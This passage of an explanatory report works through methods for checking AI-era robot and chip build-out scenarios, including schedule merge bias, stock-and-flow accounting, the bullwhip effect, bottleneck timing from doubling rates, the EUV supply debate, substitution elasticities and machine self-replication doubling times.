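So assembly will probably start late, even though each branch will probably finish on time. For assembly to have a 90% chance of starting on time, each branch would need about a 96.5% chance of finishing on time.

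Large projects have far more than three branches. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US government audit office's scheduling guidance, describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery depended directly on 57 tasks. The programme's managers had not analysed the schedule for risk, and a review had listed only one risk. If each task had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the ship would have had only a 56% chance of being delivered on time.

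Even with average task times, computed dates tend to be too early where parallel branches meet, because the next task can't start until the later branch finishes, and time gained on the other branch is lost. The Navy's report gives an example in which two parallel tasks are each expected to take 12 months, with a standard deviation of one month. On average, both will be complete after about 12.5 months, but PERT gives 12 because it follows only the path with the longest expected time. The Navy's team knew this and guessed that the bias on its own programme might be a couple of months. It kept the shortcut because the full calculation would have strained the computers of the time and because managers found a single critical path useful. Kelley and Walker objected that the shortcut biased every computed date early.

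Later studies found that the error could be serious. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias is worst when several parallel paths have similar expected lengths and large uncertainties. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulation to check simple examples from two textbooks and found errors large enough to raise doubts about whether PERT's estimates of completion time are useful at all.

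The mine and chip branches of the example fit that description fairly well, since they finish only three months apart. If the mine branch has an expected time of 39 months and the chip branch 36, each with a standard deviation of four months, and delays follow a bell curve, the chip branch finishes last about 30% of the time. On average, the later branch is ready at month 40 instead of month 39, which makes the expected finish month 46. The chance of finishing by month 45 is about 39%, whereas a calculation based only on the mine would give 50%. The chance of finishing reaches 80% at about month 49.

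With more branches, Monte Carlo simulation is easier than algebra, and GAO recommends it. The program draws a random duration for every task, runs the forward pass, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give the chance of finishing by any date, and the program can also record how often each task was critical. For a scenario, this is more informative than a single critical path because it might show that money spent on the mine would be wasted in three runs out of ten.

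The calculation above assumes that delays are independent, but in an industrial boom they often won't be. A shortage of electricians could hold up the mine, the chip plant and the robot plant together. If the branches always ran late together, the chance that all three were on time would be 70% instead of 34%. Shared causes therefore reduce the bias at the join, but they also make several tasks on the same path late in the same run. Those delays add up instead of partly cancelling out, which raises the risk of a very late finish.

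### When robots build the next factory

Both methods need a graph without loops, because the forward pass would otherwise never reach a finish. The U.S. Navy's rule is that no event may come after itself.

Giving each generation of robots and factories its own tasks unrolls the loop. In the example, people build everything for the first generation, which is ready at month 45. If its robots only have to build another robot plant and ramp it up, using metal and chips that are already available, the second generation follows 15 months later, at month 60. If they must also open a new mine, and nobody starts it before they arrive, the second generation follows 45 months later, at month 90. A checker therefore has to work out which tasks depend on the previous generation's robots. For instance, people could start the second mine at month 10 and have metal from it by month 49, before the second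 robot plant is built.

Unrolling works well for two or three generations. After that the graph mostly repeats itself, and it still gives only dates, not the number of robots in each generation. For a system that keeps reproducing, an equation relating its growth rate to its construction lags is easier to use.

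## Counting what each stage can deliver: stocks, flows and delays

A checker can use system dynamics to find how many robots a chain can deliver each year, by keeping yearly accounts for every stage. The field's standard books are Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) and John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000).

A stock changes only through its flows:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

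Robots leave the stock in service when they retire, and magnets leave a warehouse when the robot factories use them.

The scarcest requirement sets a stage's output:

output = the smallest of plant capacity and, for each input, (amount in store + new supply) ÷ need per unit

In their study, Denain and Rivière calculate component ceilings by applying this rule to a single year's supply of each part. Parts already in stock can sometimes allow output to exceed the ceiling for a while.

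New plants count only once they work:

capacity this year = last year's capacity + capacity that builders started one construction lag ago − capacity that has retired

Machines also wear out. The simplest assumption is that a fixed share of the stock retires each year. If that share is 10%, machines last ten years on average.

### Robot plants that outgrow their magnets

In this invented example, robot plants can make 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million robots in five successive years. Magnet makers can supply enough magnets for 2 million robots in the first year, and their output grows by 25% a year. A stockpile starts with enough for another million robots, and any magnets left over at the end of a year are added to it. No robots are in service at first, and 10% of those in service retire at the start of each year. The figures below are in millions, with magnets counted by the number of robots they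 would supply.

| Year | Plant capacity | New magnets | Magnets in store at start | Robots built | Robots in service at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.125 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.91 | 1.625 | 5.53 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.88 | 0 | 4.88 | 15.2 |

If the plants had always run at full capacity, 28.6 million robots would be in service at the end. The magnet supply limits that number to 15.2 million. In year five, more than two-thirds of the plant capacity is idle.

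New magnet supply falls short of the plants' needs in year three, but the stockpile covers the gap, so anyone watching only robot output would see three years of uninterrupted doubling. The stockpile grows until the end of year two. If a magnet plant takes two years to build, its owner has to begin construction at the start of year two, when the stockpile is twice its original size, to relieve the shortage in year four. An owner who waits until the stockpile has visibly shrunk, at the end of year three, gets new magnets at the start of year six.

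The robot makers have the same difficulty. If their plants also take two years to build, at the start of year three they can make 4 million robots a year and are building capacity for another 12 million. Output has not yet fallen short when they commit to the plants that will stand idle.

A bigger stockpile would help very little. Enough magnets for another million robots would raise output in year four to 6.53 million, but output in year five would still be 4.88 million. Faster growth in supply would help far more. If supply grew by 50% a year instead of 25%, output would reach 12.4 million in year five, and about 25 million robots would be in service.

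The fall in output at the end depends on magnet makers producing more than the robot plants need in the first two years and somebody storing the surplus, which may be too generous an assumption. If the magnet makers produced only what they could sell, the original stockpile would run down to almost nothing in year three, and annual output would be 1, 2, 4, 4.03 and 4.88 million robots. Output would stall in year four instead of peaking, and about 13.9 million robots would be in service at the end.

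A quick check for any such table is that total production over the period can't exceed the opening stockpile plus all new supply. Here that is enough for 17.4 million robots. The claim needs 31 million, so it fails whatever the timing.

The invented 25% is low, but not absurdly so. Denain and Rivière think present expansion plans make a quadrupling of reducer output by 2030 a reasonable floor, which is about 32% a year from 2025. If demand surges, they estimate a 10- to 30-fold increase, or 58% to 97% a year, so even the top of the range is just short of doubling annually. The analysis of chains in which everything supposedly doubles at once gives the formula for when such a limit binds.

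Retirement matters less in this example, but the retirement rule still changes the answer. If every robot lasted exactly ten years, none would retire within the five years, and 17.4 million would be in service. Assuming that a fixed share retires each year tends to overstate retirements in a fast-growing stock, because most of the machines are young, but it could understate them if early models break down often.

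### Why people misjudge stocks

These sums are easy, but people who skip them and judge by eye often get the answer wrong. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

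Nearly all the students read the flows correctly, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The store fills for as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, at minute 13. Instead, 29% of the students chose minute 8, when the net inflow was greatest, and 17% thought the graph didn't contain the answer.

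Cronin and colleagues then tested other likely explanations for the errors by shortening the graph to 12 minutes, replacing it with a table or a written description, and changing the shop into a bathtub. None of these changes reliably improved the answers. In another version, undergraduates could leave a one-hour session as soon as they had every answer right. On the first attempt, 16% correctly identified the fullest moment and 13% the emptiest. Those who eventually solved both needed 4.6 attempts on average. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, a later experiment with 400 participants, found that people made the same errors.

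Cronin and colleagues attribute the mistake to people expecting a stock to follow the same pattern as the flow into it. They note that this rule of thumb works when the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. The mistake therefore does no harm in scenarios where everything keeps doubling, but it matters as soon as growth slows. In the magnet example, output falls by 12% in year five, yet the number of robots in service rises by a third. If output then stayed at 4.88 million a year, the stock would keep rising until retirements matched production, at about 49 million robots.

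### Filling the supply line

Yearly tables leave out the goods that are on their way. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, treats these as a separate stock, the supply line, which orders fill and deliveries drain. Inside a factory, the equivalent stock is work in progress, the units that workers have started but not finished. When the flow is steady, its size follows from a simple rule known as Little's law:

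units in the supply line = units delivered per week × weeks from order to delivery

A shop that wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver must keep 6,000 on order. Likewise, if a robot spends three months on the production line, a plant that finishes 4 million a year always has a million unfinished robots.

Suppliers must deliver the parts for that first million before the plant can run at its full rate. While a new line fills up, it takes in motors and magnets but delivers no robots. The extra demand continues as long as output grows, because the parts taken in today must match the larger output three months from now. If magnets go in at the beginning, the plant starts 19% more robots than it finishes when output doubles every year, and 41% more when it doubles every six months. A checker who multiplies finished robots by magnets per robot will therefore get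 a figure that actual demand exceeds by 19% or 41%.

Even a single jump in sales has a large effect on suppliers. Sterman simulates a firm that sells 10,000 units a week, takes eight weeks to make each one and tries to keep four weeks of sales in stock. Orders suddenly rise by 20% and stay there. The firm eventually needs 96,000 units in progress instead of 80,000, and 48,000 in stock instead of 40,000, so it must start 24,000 more units than it ships. Production starts peak about four weeks after the jump, at more than 42% above their original level, and later settle at 20% above. For several weeks, finished output is still lower than shipments, so the stock keeps falling.

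The firm's suppliers face a 42% surge in demand, much of it temporary. Each supplier must also raise its own stocks and work in progress, so the swing grows as it passes up the supply chain. Sterman finds this pattern in American industry, where the monthly growth rate of output has varied about one and a half times as much for materials as for consumer goods. Oil and gas drilling fluctuates about three times as much as oil and gas production.

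### How late deliveries turn a shortage into a glut

The surge in Sterman's simulation fades smoothly because the firm keeps track of what it has already started. Buyers who forget about orders that haven't arrived yet can do much worse.

An imaginary robot factory uses 100 tonnes of magnets a month, has a target stock of 200 tonnes, and waits three months for each delivery. Its use then rises to 120 tonnes a month and stays there. A forgetful buyer orders each month's use plus the whole gap between the stock and its target, ignoring the deliveries still to come, while a careful buyer counts them.

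| Month | Forgetful buyer: order | Forgetful buyer: store | Careful buyer: order | Careful buyer: store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 120 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| 6 | 60 | 260 | 120 | 200 |
| 7 | 20 | 300 | 120 | 200 |
| 8 | 20 | 300 | 120 | 200 |
| 9 | 80 | 240 | 120 | 200 |
| 10 | 180 | 140 | 120 | 200 |
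| 11 | 280 | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| 12 | 320 | 0 | 120 | 200 |

Both stores shrink at first, because nothing ordered after the change can arrive before month four. The careful buyer places one large order to cover the 60 tonnes the store will lose in the meantime, and then orders 120 tonnes a month. The forgetful buyer orders extra for the same missing magnets three months in a row. When the extra orders have all arrived, the store overshoots to 300 tonnes, so the buyer nearly stops ordering, and three months later the store is empty. The magnet maker sees orders go from 180 tonnes to 20 and then to 320, although the factory has used 120 tonnes every month.

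Forrester began work on this problem when managers from General Electric's household appliance division came to see him. In some months their factories couldn't keep up even when staff worked overtime, and in others the managers wanted to lay off half the staff. Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, recounts one episode in which retail sales rose by 10%. Shops and wholesalers each ordered more than they needed while they waited for deliveries, and orders at the factory jumped by 51%. After about six months the goods had arrived and the shops had far too many, and production eventually dropped to 3% below where it had started. Forrester calculated that the company's ordering policies could produce swings like these even if customers bought the same amount every month.

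Shortages can make sensible buyers behave in the same way. When a supplier rations scarce stock among its customers, a customer can gain by ordering more than it wants. Sterman calls these inflated orders "phantom orders". They would be a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to build a magnet plant in the early years of a robot boom, because the order book would overstate demand.

How much of this to include in a check depends on who places the orders. Sterman argues that delays make some amplification unavoidable, but that poor decisions cause repeated boom and bust. He cites experiments in which people produce these swings even when nothing rewards over-ordering. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion of robot production, so some of this waste seems likely in their scenario. If a single planner could see every order, most of it might disappear. In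 either case, the accounting rules give the most that the chain could deliver, and bad ordering can only reduce the amount delivered.

### A population model of humanoid robots

Some forecasts apply the same bookkeeping to the whole world's robots with a single equation. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoid robots as a population with births and deaths. Their stock is a, the number of working humanoids in billions, and it changes according to

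da/dt = G + r_A × a × e^(K_R × a) − δ × a

G is external production, which people organise. The middle term is production to which existing robots contribute. In this term, r_A is the number of new robots each existing robot helps to make per year while robots are few, and K_R determines whether that number rises or falls as robots become common. The last term is losses, where δ is the share of the stock that retires per year.

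For external production they use another equation:

da/dt = (q + r × a) × e^(K × a^γ)

Here q is a constant flow of about 10,500 robots a year, and r × a, with r about 0.65 per year, represents an industry that expands with the number of robots in use. K is negative, so the exponential factor slows growth as the stock rises. At a billion robots, the factor has fallen to 0.15 and the stock grows by about 10% a year. This equation gives the net change in robots in service, after retirements, so it can't simply replace G in the first equation.

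If people stopped making robots altogether, the stock would grow only if robots helped to make new ones faster than old ones retired. Zaccone and colleagues express this as a ratio:

P = (r_A ÷ δ) × e^(K_R × a)

The stock grows when P is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. When K_R is zero, P is the number of new robots that an average robot helps to make before it retires. With a ten-year life, δ is 0.1, so each robot must account for more than a tenth of a new robot every year. Adding external production gives four regimes:

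| Regime | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Externally manufactured | Robots contribute almost nothing to production | The stock depends on factories that people run |
| Android-assisted | Robots contribute, but less than external production does | Production rises, but still depends mainly on people |
| Self-sustaining but saturated | r_A exceeds δ and K_R is negative | Without external production, the stock settles at a fixed level |
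| Self-amplifying | K_R is zero and r_A exceeds δ, or K_R is positive and P is above 1 | The stock grows until something outside the model stops it |

The saturated level is ln(r_A ÷ δ) ÷ |K_R|. For example, if r_A is 0.2, δ is 0.1 and K_R is −0.05, the stock settles at 13.9 billion robots. If K_R is zero instead, the number of robots keeps doubling about every seven years. A small change in K_R, which nobody has measured, therefore determines whether the stock has a limit.

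Zaccone and colleagues fitted their equation for external production to a projected curve, because no good record of real robots exists. They built the curve from an estimate of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a Morgan Stanley projection of about a billion in 2050, and filled in the years between using the shape of a forecast for the United States. The equation matches the curve better than simpler growth laws do, but this shows only that it can reproduce a forecast. They didn't fit the robot-assisted term to anything.

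The external equation gives about 4 billion humanoids by 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. To find what it would take for robots to match the human population, Zaccone and colleagues add one term for robot-assisted production net of losses. With K_R at zero, this extra growth would have to be about 3% of the stock per year from 2050 for robots to equal people in number by 2100. To reach that point by 2050, it would have to be about 27% per year from 2035. They present these rates as thresholds, not forecasts.

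The model is less useful for checking a build-out chain. It has no construction lag, so robots add to production the moment they enter service, and it does not track magnets, chips or energy separately. A shortage can enter only through the growth parameters, so the user must already know how severe it will be. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that their single number for robot-assisted production combines mining, chip-making, assembly and much else, and that real industrial autonomy would require several linked chains to work without people.

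Their sensitivity test does show which data would be worth collecting. They tried 4,096 combinations of uncertain inputs and calculated the r_A needed, without external production, for robots to equal people by 2100. The required value was typically 0.18 per year, and nearly always between 0.1 and 0.34. It depended most on how long robots last and hardly at all on how many existed in 2025. They recommend recording production and retirements separately, along with the share of robot manufacturing that robots do. A count of robots in service can't replace these figures, since it would rise by one million whether factories built 1.1 million and 100,000 wore out or factories built 3 million and 2 million wore out.

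## When everything is said to double at once: finding the link that binds

Yearly accounts like those for the magnets need figures for every stage, but most scenarios give less, often only a doubling time for each industry. A checker can still work out when one industry will run short of another's output from their two doubling times and a starting ratio.

Suppose demand for an input doubles every d₁ years and its supply doubles every d₂ years, where d₂ is longer. If D₀ and S₀ are the yearly amounts at the start, then after t years

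demand = D₀ × 2^(t/d₁)

supply = S₀ × 2^(t/d₂)

The headroom, S₀ ÷ D₀, is how many times over the starting supply could meet the starting demand. The input binds, meaning that it begins to limit output, when demand catches up with supply. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂) = headroom

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides, which turns a multiple into a number of doublings, gives

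t = log₂(headroom) ÷ (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

The first part is the number of doublings the headroom allows. The part in brackets is how many more doublings demand goes through than supply each year. Once the input binds, output can grow only as fast as the input, so it doubles every d₂ years. If supply grows at least as fast as demand, the input never binds.

According to Denain and Rivière, manufacturers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025, production was doubling every six months, and the world's supply of reducers would be enough for 500,000 a year. That is about 31 times the number built in 2025, or just under five doublings.

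| Reducer supply | Years until it binds | Humanoids a year at that point | Humanoids a year after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Doubles every two years | 3.3 | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| Doubles every year | 5.0 | 15.6 million | 32 million |
| Doubles every six months | Never | – | 66 million |

Counting from mid-2025, the limit binds around the end of 2027 if supply stays fixed, in late 2028 if supply doubles every two years, and in mid-2030 if supply doubles every year.

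The headroom estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If other buyers keep half the reducers, the limit binds only six months earlier when supply is fixed, and a year earlier when supply doubles every year. The growth rates matter more, especially when they are close together. If reducer supply doubled every nine months, the limit would take 7.4 years to bind.

The six-month doubling time is the least reliable number here. Denain and Rivière say the current pace is probably anomalous, and in their own scenario they assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. With a nine-month doubling time throughout, the limit binds after 3.7 years if supply is fixed, 6 years if supply doubles every two years, and 15 years if it doubles every year. A slower boom might therefore not reach the limit before a scenario ends.

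The formula also fits the earlier magnet example, where a headroom of 2 and supply growth of 25% a year put the crossing 1.5 years after the first year, in year three. It leaves out stockpiles, like the one that delayed the drop in output in that example, and assumes that supply grows smoothly. If suppliers start building only when they see a shortage, supply stays fixed until their first new plant opens.

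### How the bottleneck moves

When a shortage ends, output rises only until the next one. Suppose the makers of one part after another expand so much that their part stops mattering, while the supply of everything else stays fixed. With Denain and Rivière's component ceilings, output rises like this:

| Parts no longer scarce | Humanoids a year | What limits output now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | Planetary and cycloidal reducers |
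| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | Cycloidal reducers |
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 1 million | Strain-wave reducers |
| All reducers | 1.25 million | Torque sensors and encoders |
| All reducers, torque sensors and encoders | 1.5 million | Planetary roller screws |

When demand grows exponentially, these shortages arrive close together. The highest ceiling in the list, for servo motors, is nine times the lowest, but demand that doubles every six months passes all the ceilings between 2.5 and 4.1 years after the start. An unlimited supply of reducers would give robot makers only eight more months before the next shortage.

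A checker can rank the links by how many more robots one extra unit of each part would allow, which economists call the part's shadow price. Planetary and cycloidal reducers limit output to the same number of robots, so an extra planetary reducer adds nothing by itself, just like an extra servo motor. Six more planetary reducers and four more cycloidal ones would together allow one more robot. If planetary reducers were the only limit, one more would allow a sixth of a robot, since each robot uses six.

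In a larger model it is easier to raise the capacity of each link by 10% in turn, rerun the yearly accounts, and compare how many robots each change adds per dollar. Links that add nothing alone are worth testing in pairs. The ranking can change from year to year, so a checker should repeat the test for each year. For example, if roller-screw makers have a ceiling three times as high as reducer makers today but don't expand, while reducer supply doubles every year, the screws become the binding link after 3.3 years.

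AI hardware has been through something similar. Tunguz's *The AI Bullwhip* describes shortages of graphics processors in 2023, memory and flash storage in 2024–2025, ordinary processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026. This is an investor's summary, not a measurement, but it suggests that adding more of the scarcest part would have helped for only a year or two at a time.

### Why a small sector can hold up a large one

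A sector's small share of output is weak evidence that it won't be a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel compared the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI computing with the cost of the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips, about $1.2 billion. The machines are about 2.4% of the total.

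If the price of ASML's machines rose tenfold, the gigawatt would cost only about 22% more, so buyers could probably afford it. But if ASML couldn't make the machines, the other $49 billion would buy buildings and power supplies without the advanced chips to go in them. A sector's small share of the cost shows that expanding it is affordable, but how soon it can expand depends on its build times and suppliers.

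Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* includes a case like this. The industries that make equipment and materials for other industries are only a small fraction of US production, and reorganising the economy around them limits early growth. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth in his model, because these industries can't physically grow any faster.

### The dispute over leading-edge chips

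The reader who doubted, under Binder's technical post, that money could overcome the long lead times of chip production was thinking of the most advanced chips. Binder's answer was that an economy can make up for a small sector's long lead times by building more of it. The arithmetic behind this is straightforward. If capacity doubles every T years and a plant takes L years to build, steady growth requires

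capacity under construction = working capacity × (2^(L/T) − 1)

An advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. For capacity to double every year, the capacity under construction would always have to be 3 to 15 times the capacity in operation. The chip industry could not pay for that today, but an economy that reinvests nearly everything might be able to.

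Binder conceded that he hadn't looked at chips in detail, and that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a broader sector.

The Samsung engineer's post gives the best case for the reader's view. It puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembling a machine and setting it up in a plant takes seven to nine months. Making a wafer of chips can take months, and a plant making the most advanced chips needs one to two years of trial runs before enough of them work. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. Humanoid robots would add little because machines already do almost everything in these plants except maintenance and repair. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable robots, would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from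 14% to only 17–18% over the next two or three years, but calls this "ultimately a guess".

Orders for chip-making tools in 2026 offer some evidence. In October 2025, ASML (2025) expected only that its 2026 sales would at least match those of 2025. By April 2026, ASML (2026) was forecasting at least €36 billion. By October its forecast was €44–45 billion, about 36% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expected its sales of tools for memory plants to rise by about 75%. It had also planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

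Even so, demand grew faster. RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects planned supply to fall short in 2027 and 2028. ASML is now looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, and Tom's Hardware reports that some customers already want to secure machines for 2030.

Judging by these figures, the engineer seems to underestimate what money can do. Lithography machines are durable, so each year's shipments add to the existing stock. Suppose this year's shipments add 14% to advanced chip capacity, no machines retire, and shipments then grow by 30% a year. Capacity would grow by about 16% next year and 18% the year after. Under its commercial plans, ASML could therefore deliver roughly the increase that the engineer expected from advanced AI and robots together.

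From the same starting point, shipments would have to rise about sevenfold to double capacity within a year, and then double every year after that to keep up that pace. At 30% growth, the sevenfold rise alone would take over seven years. The engineer says it would justify a change of mind if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Two years of 30% growth would bring ASML to about 110 a year.

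Sales figures can make supply look more responsive than it is, because they include price rises. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* finds that price rises account for most of the chip market's growth, which is 11% in constant dollars. When a link binds, buyers usually spend much more and get only a little more. The 11% figure covers all chips, so production of the scarcest kinds may be growing faster.

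The chip industry's history offers some weaker evidence. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the industry has used improved hardware in its own work for decades and has grown faster than the world economy, but never explosively. However, people still did much of that work, and the industry had no reason to build more plants than it needed to meet demand.

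The reader who commented on Binder's post also suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* notes that AI chips use only a small part of manufacturing capacity, so AI companies could at first outbid other buyers for capacity at existing plants. If they used a tenth of the suitable capacity (an invented figure), demand doubled every year, and supply grew by 30% a year, the formula gives 5.3 years before chips bind. With headroom of 5.6 instead of 10, chips would bind after four years, at the end of the fourth doubling. The real headroom for leading-edge chips could be much smaller, because AI companies are already among the main buyers.

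### Whether users can switch to something else

The main objection to bottleneck arguments is substitution. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises and engineers look for ways to use less of it. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they can do this, as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Users switch easily when the elasticity is 2, but at zero the proportions are fixed, and a robot needs six planetary reducers whatever they cost.

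Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula for this. For two inputs A and B that start out equally important, it is

output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

Both inputs start at 1. If B never grows, output rises by these multiples:

| Elasticity | A grows tenfold | A grows a hundredfold | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
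| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The extra A adds nothing to output if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, but raises it thirtyfold if the elasticity of substitution is 2. At any elasticity below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output, however much A is added.

Under this formula, whether a small cost share is reassuring depends on the elasticity. If the scarce input starts at 2% of costs, output can grow up to fiftyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, but less than threefold at 0.2. The share also rises as the other inputs grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, it goes from 2% to 17% once they have grown tenfold.

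Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. They think it would have to be below about a third to prevent massive increases in output, and that slow-growing inputs such as land, energy or machinery are unlikely to block explosive growth.

This is less reassuring for a fast build-out. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years or less, but a scenario in which everything doubles every six months needs growth of 300% a year. Their elasticities also describe whole economies changing their mix of workers and machines. The elasticity for gearboxes in a finished robot design is close to zero until engineers change the design.

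Their formula also assumes that the economy can move its inputs to wherever they are scarce. In one example, a tenth of tasks can't be automated, the elasticity is 0.5, and output rises a hundredfold. If inputs couldn't move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, the formula would give only a tenfold rise. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* calls specialised hardware a meaningful obstacle to moving inputs this way. For example, a spare excavator can't polish lenses for lithography tools.

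Aluminium for copper is probably the easiest substitution. Binder notes that an aluminium wire has about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire carrying the same current but half the weight, and that most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for most industrial uses but awkward in a robot's wrist. The switch also moves some of the demand to power stations, since smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Replacing 10 million tonnes of copper with half that weight of aluminium would take about 75 terawatt-hours, the yearly output of eight or nine large power stations, before subtracting the energy saved on copper.

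Another reader of Binder's post suggested that production of older chips would be much easier to scale up than production of those that need EUV. Of the 121 lithography machines that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026, only 17 were EUV. Older chips could control a robot's joints, but they need more electricity to do the same heavy AI computing, so switching to them would increase the demand on power stations. It might not avoid the wait for chipmaking tools either, because Fouquet's warning about supply was not limited to EUV machines.

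Replacing dexterous hands with simple grippers would save many gears. If a hand design with 50 extra actuators per robot lowers the reducer ceiling to 194,000 humanoids, going back to grippers restores it to 500,000. With demand doubling every six months, that delays the shortage by about eight months. But the robots can then do only the jobs that grippers can handle, so the scenario's author has to reduce demand as well.

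Converting car plants provides only buildings, and an extra assembly plant adds no robots while reducers are the bottleneck. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* tests the same idea for the whole US economy with a model that allows existing buildings and machines to be scrapped and their parts reused. This brings forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most, because people still need most of what the existing capital produces, and much of the surplus is housing, which is little use for building factories.

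A substitute may also need a new industry to produce it. When the United States turned to synthetic rubber in the Second World War, building the industry from almost nothing took four years even with massive government funding, as Denain and Rivière note.

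## Doubling times when machines build machines

If a system of machines makes its own equipment without outside suppliers, its doubling time depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment produces each year and how soon the new equipment starts working.

### Two quick estimates

The simplest estimate divides the value of an industry's equipment by the value the industry adds in a year. Forethought did this for US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturing would need about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1) to produce as much capital as it already has.

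Forethought's note gives both totals in billions, which can't be right. Both come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose figures for all private plant and equipment add up to about $27 trillion, according to the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*. If the totals are in trillions, manufacturing holds a fifth of that plant and equipment, which is plausible. The wrong unit doesn't affect the ratio. The note's appendix also inverts the formula, dividing value added by capital. The result, 0.48 per year, is a growth rate, not a doubling time.

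Forethought then divides the two years by a factor of two to four, reasoning that AI would run factories much better than people do, and arrives at a year or less. It bases this factor on its estimate for an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. It estimates that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. With twice as many manual workers as well, it expects a one-time increase in physical output of perhaps tenfold. It considers the combined productivity factor of six too aggressive for robots, because new factories are hard to make quickly.

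Both adjustments look generous. Doubling welders' speed may only reduce the number of welders a shipyard needs, and a cleverer operator doesn't make a furnace melt more steel. US mines already run at about 85% of capacity, so they couldn't supply ten times the ore without a lot of new equipment.

The two-year figure also leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories. Power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of value they add, so including them would probably lengthen the estimate. Replacing the workers would lengthen it much less. In Binder's central case, replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies and 5 cents' worth of data centre. Even if all $2.6 trillion of value added were such wages, replacing them would add only 7% to the capital.

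Forethought's second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. It assumes robots that cost the same as today's, do any physical task as well as a person, and reproduce without human help. A basic calculation gives about five months, but Forethought considers this too simple and raises it to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less because robot makers would no longer have to pay for human planning and design work, which might be half the cost. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

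The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". About a year fits the note's adjustments better, although a few years would be closer to the precedents it cites (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars), which have each doubled about every two years.

### Why payback time is not doubling time

Binder calculates an even shorter payback time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If the robot costs $100,000, the payback time is four and a half months, close to Forethought's five. Yet Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double, roughly nine times as long as the six-week payback.

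Labour earns the $30 an hour when it has a factory to work in. A second robot in the same factory, without a second set of machines, would earn much less. To double output, the robots have to build another set of robots and another factory, with its power supply and machine tools.

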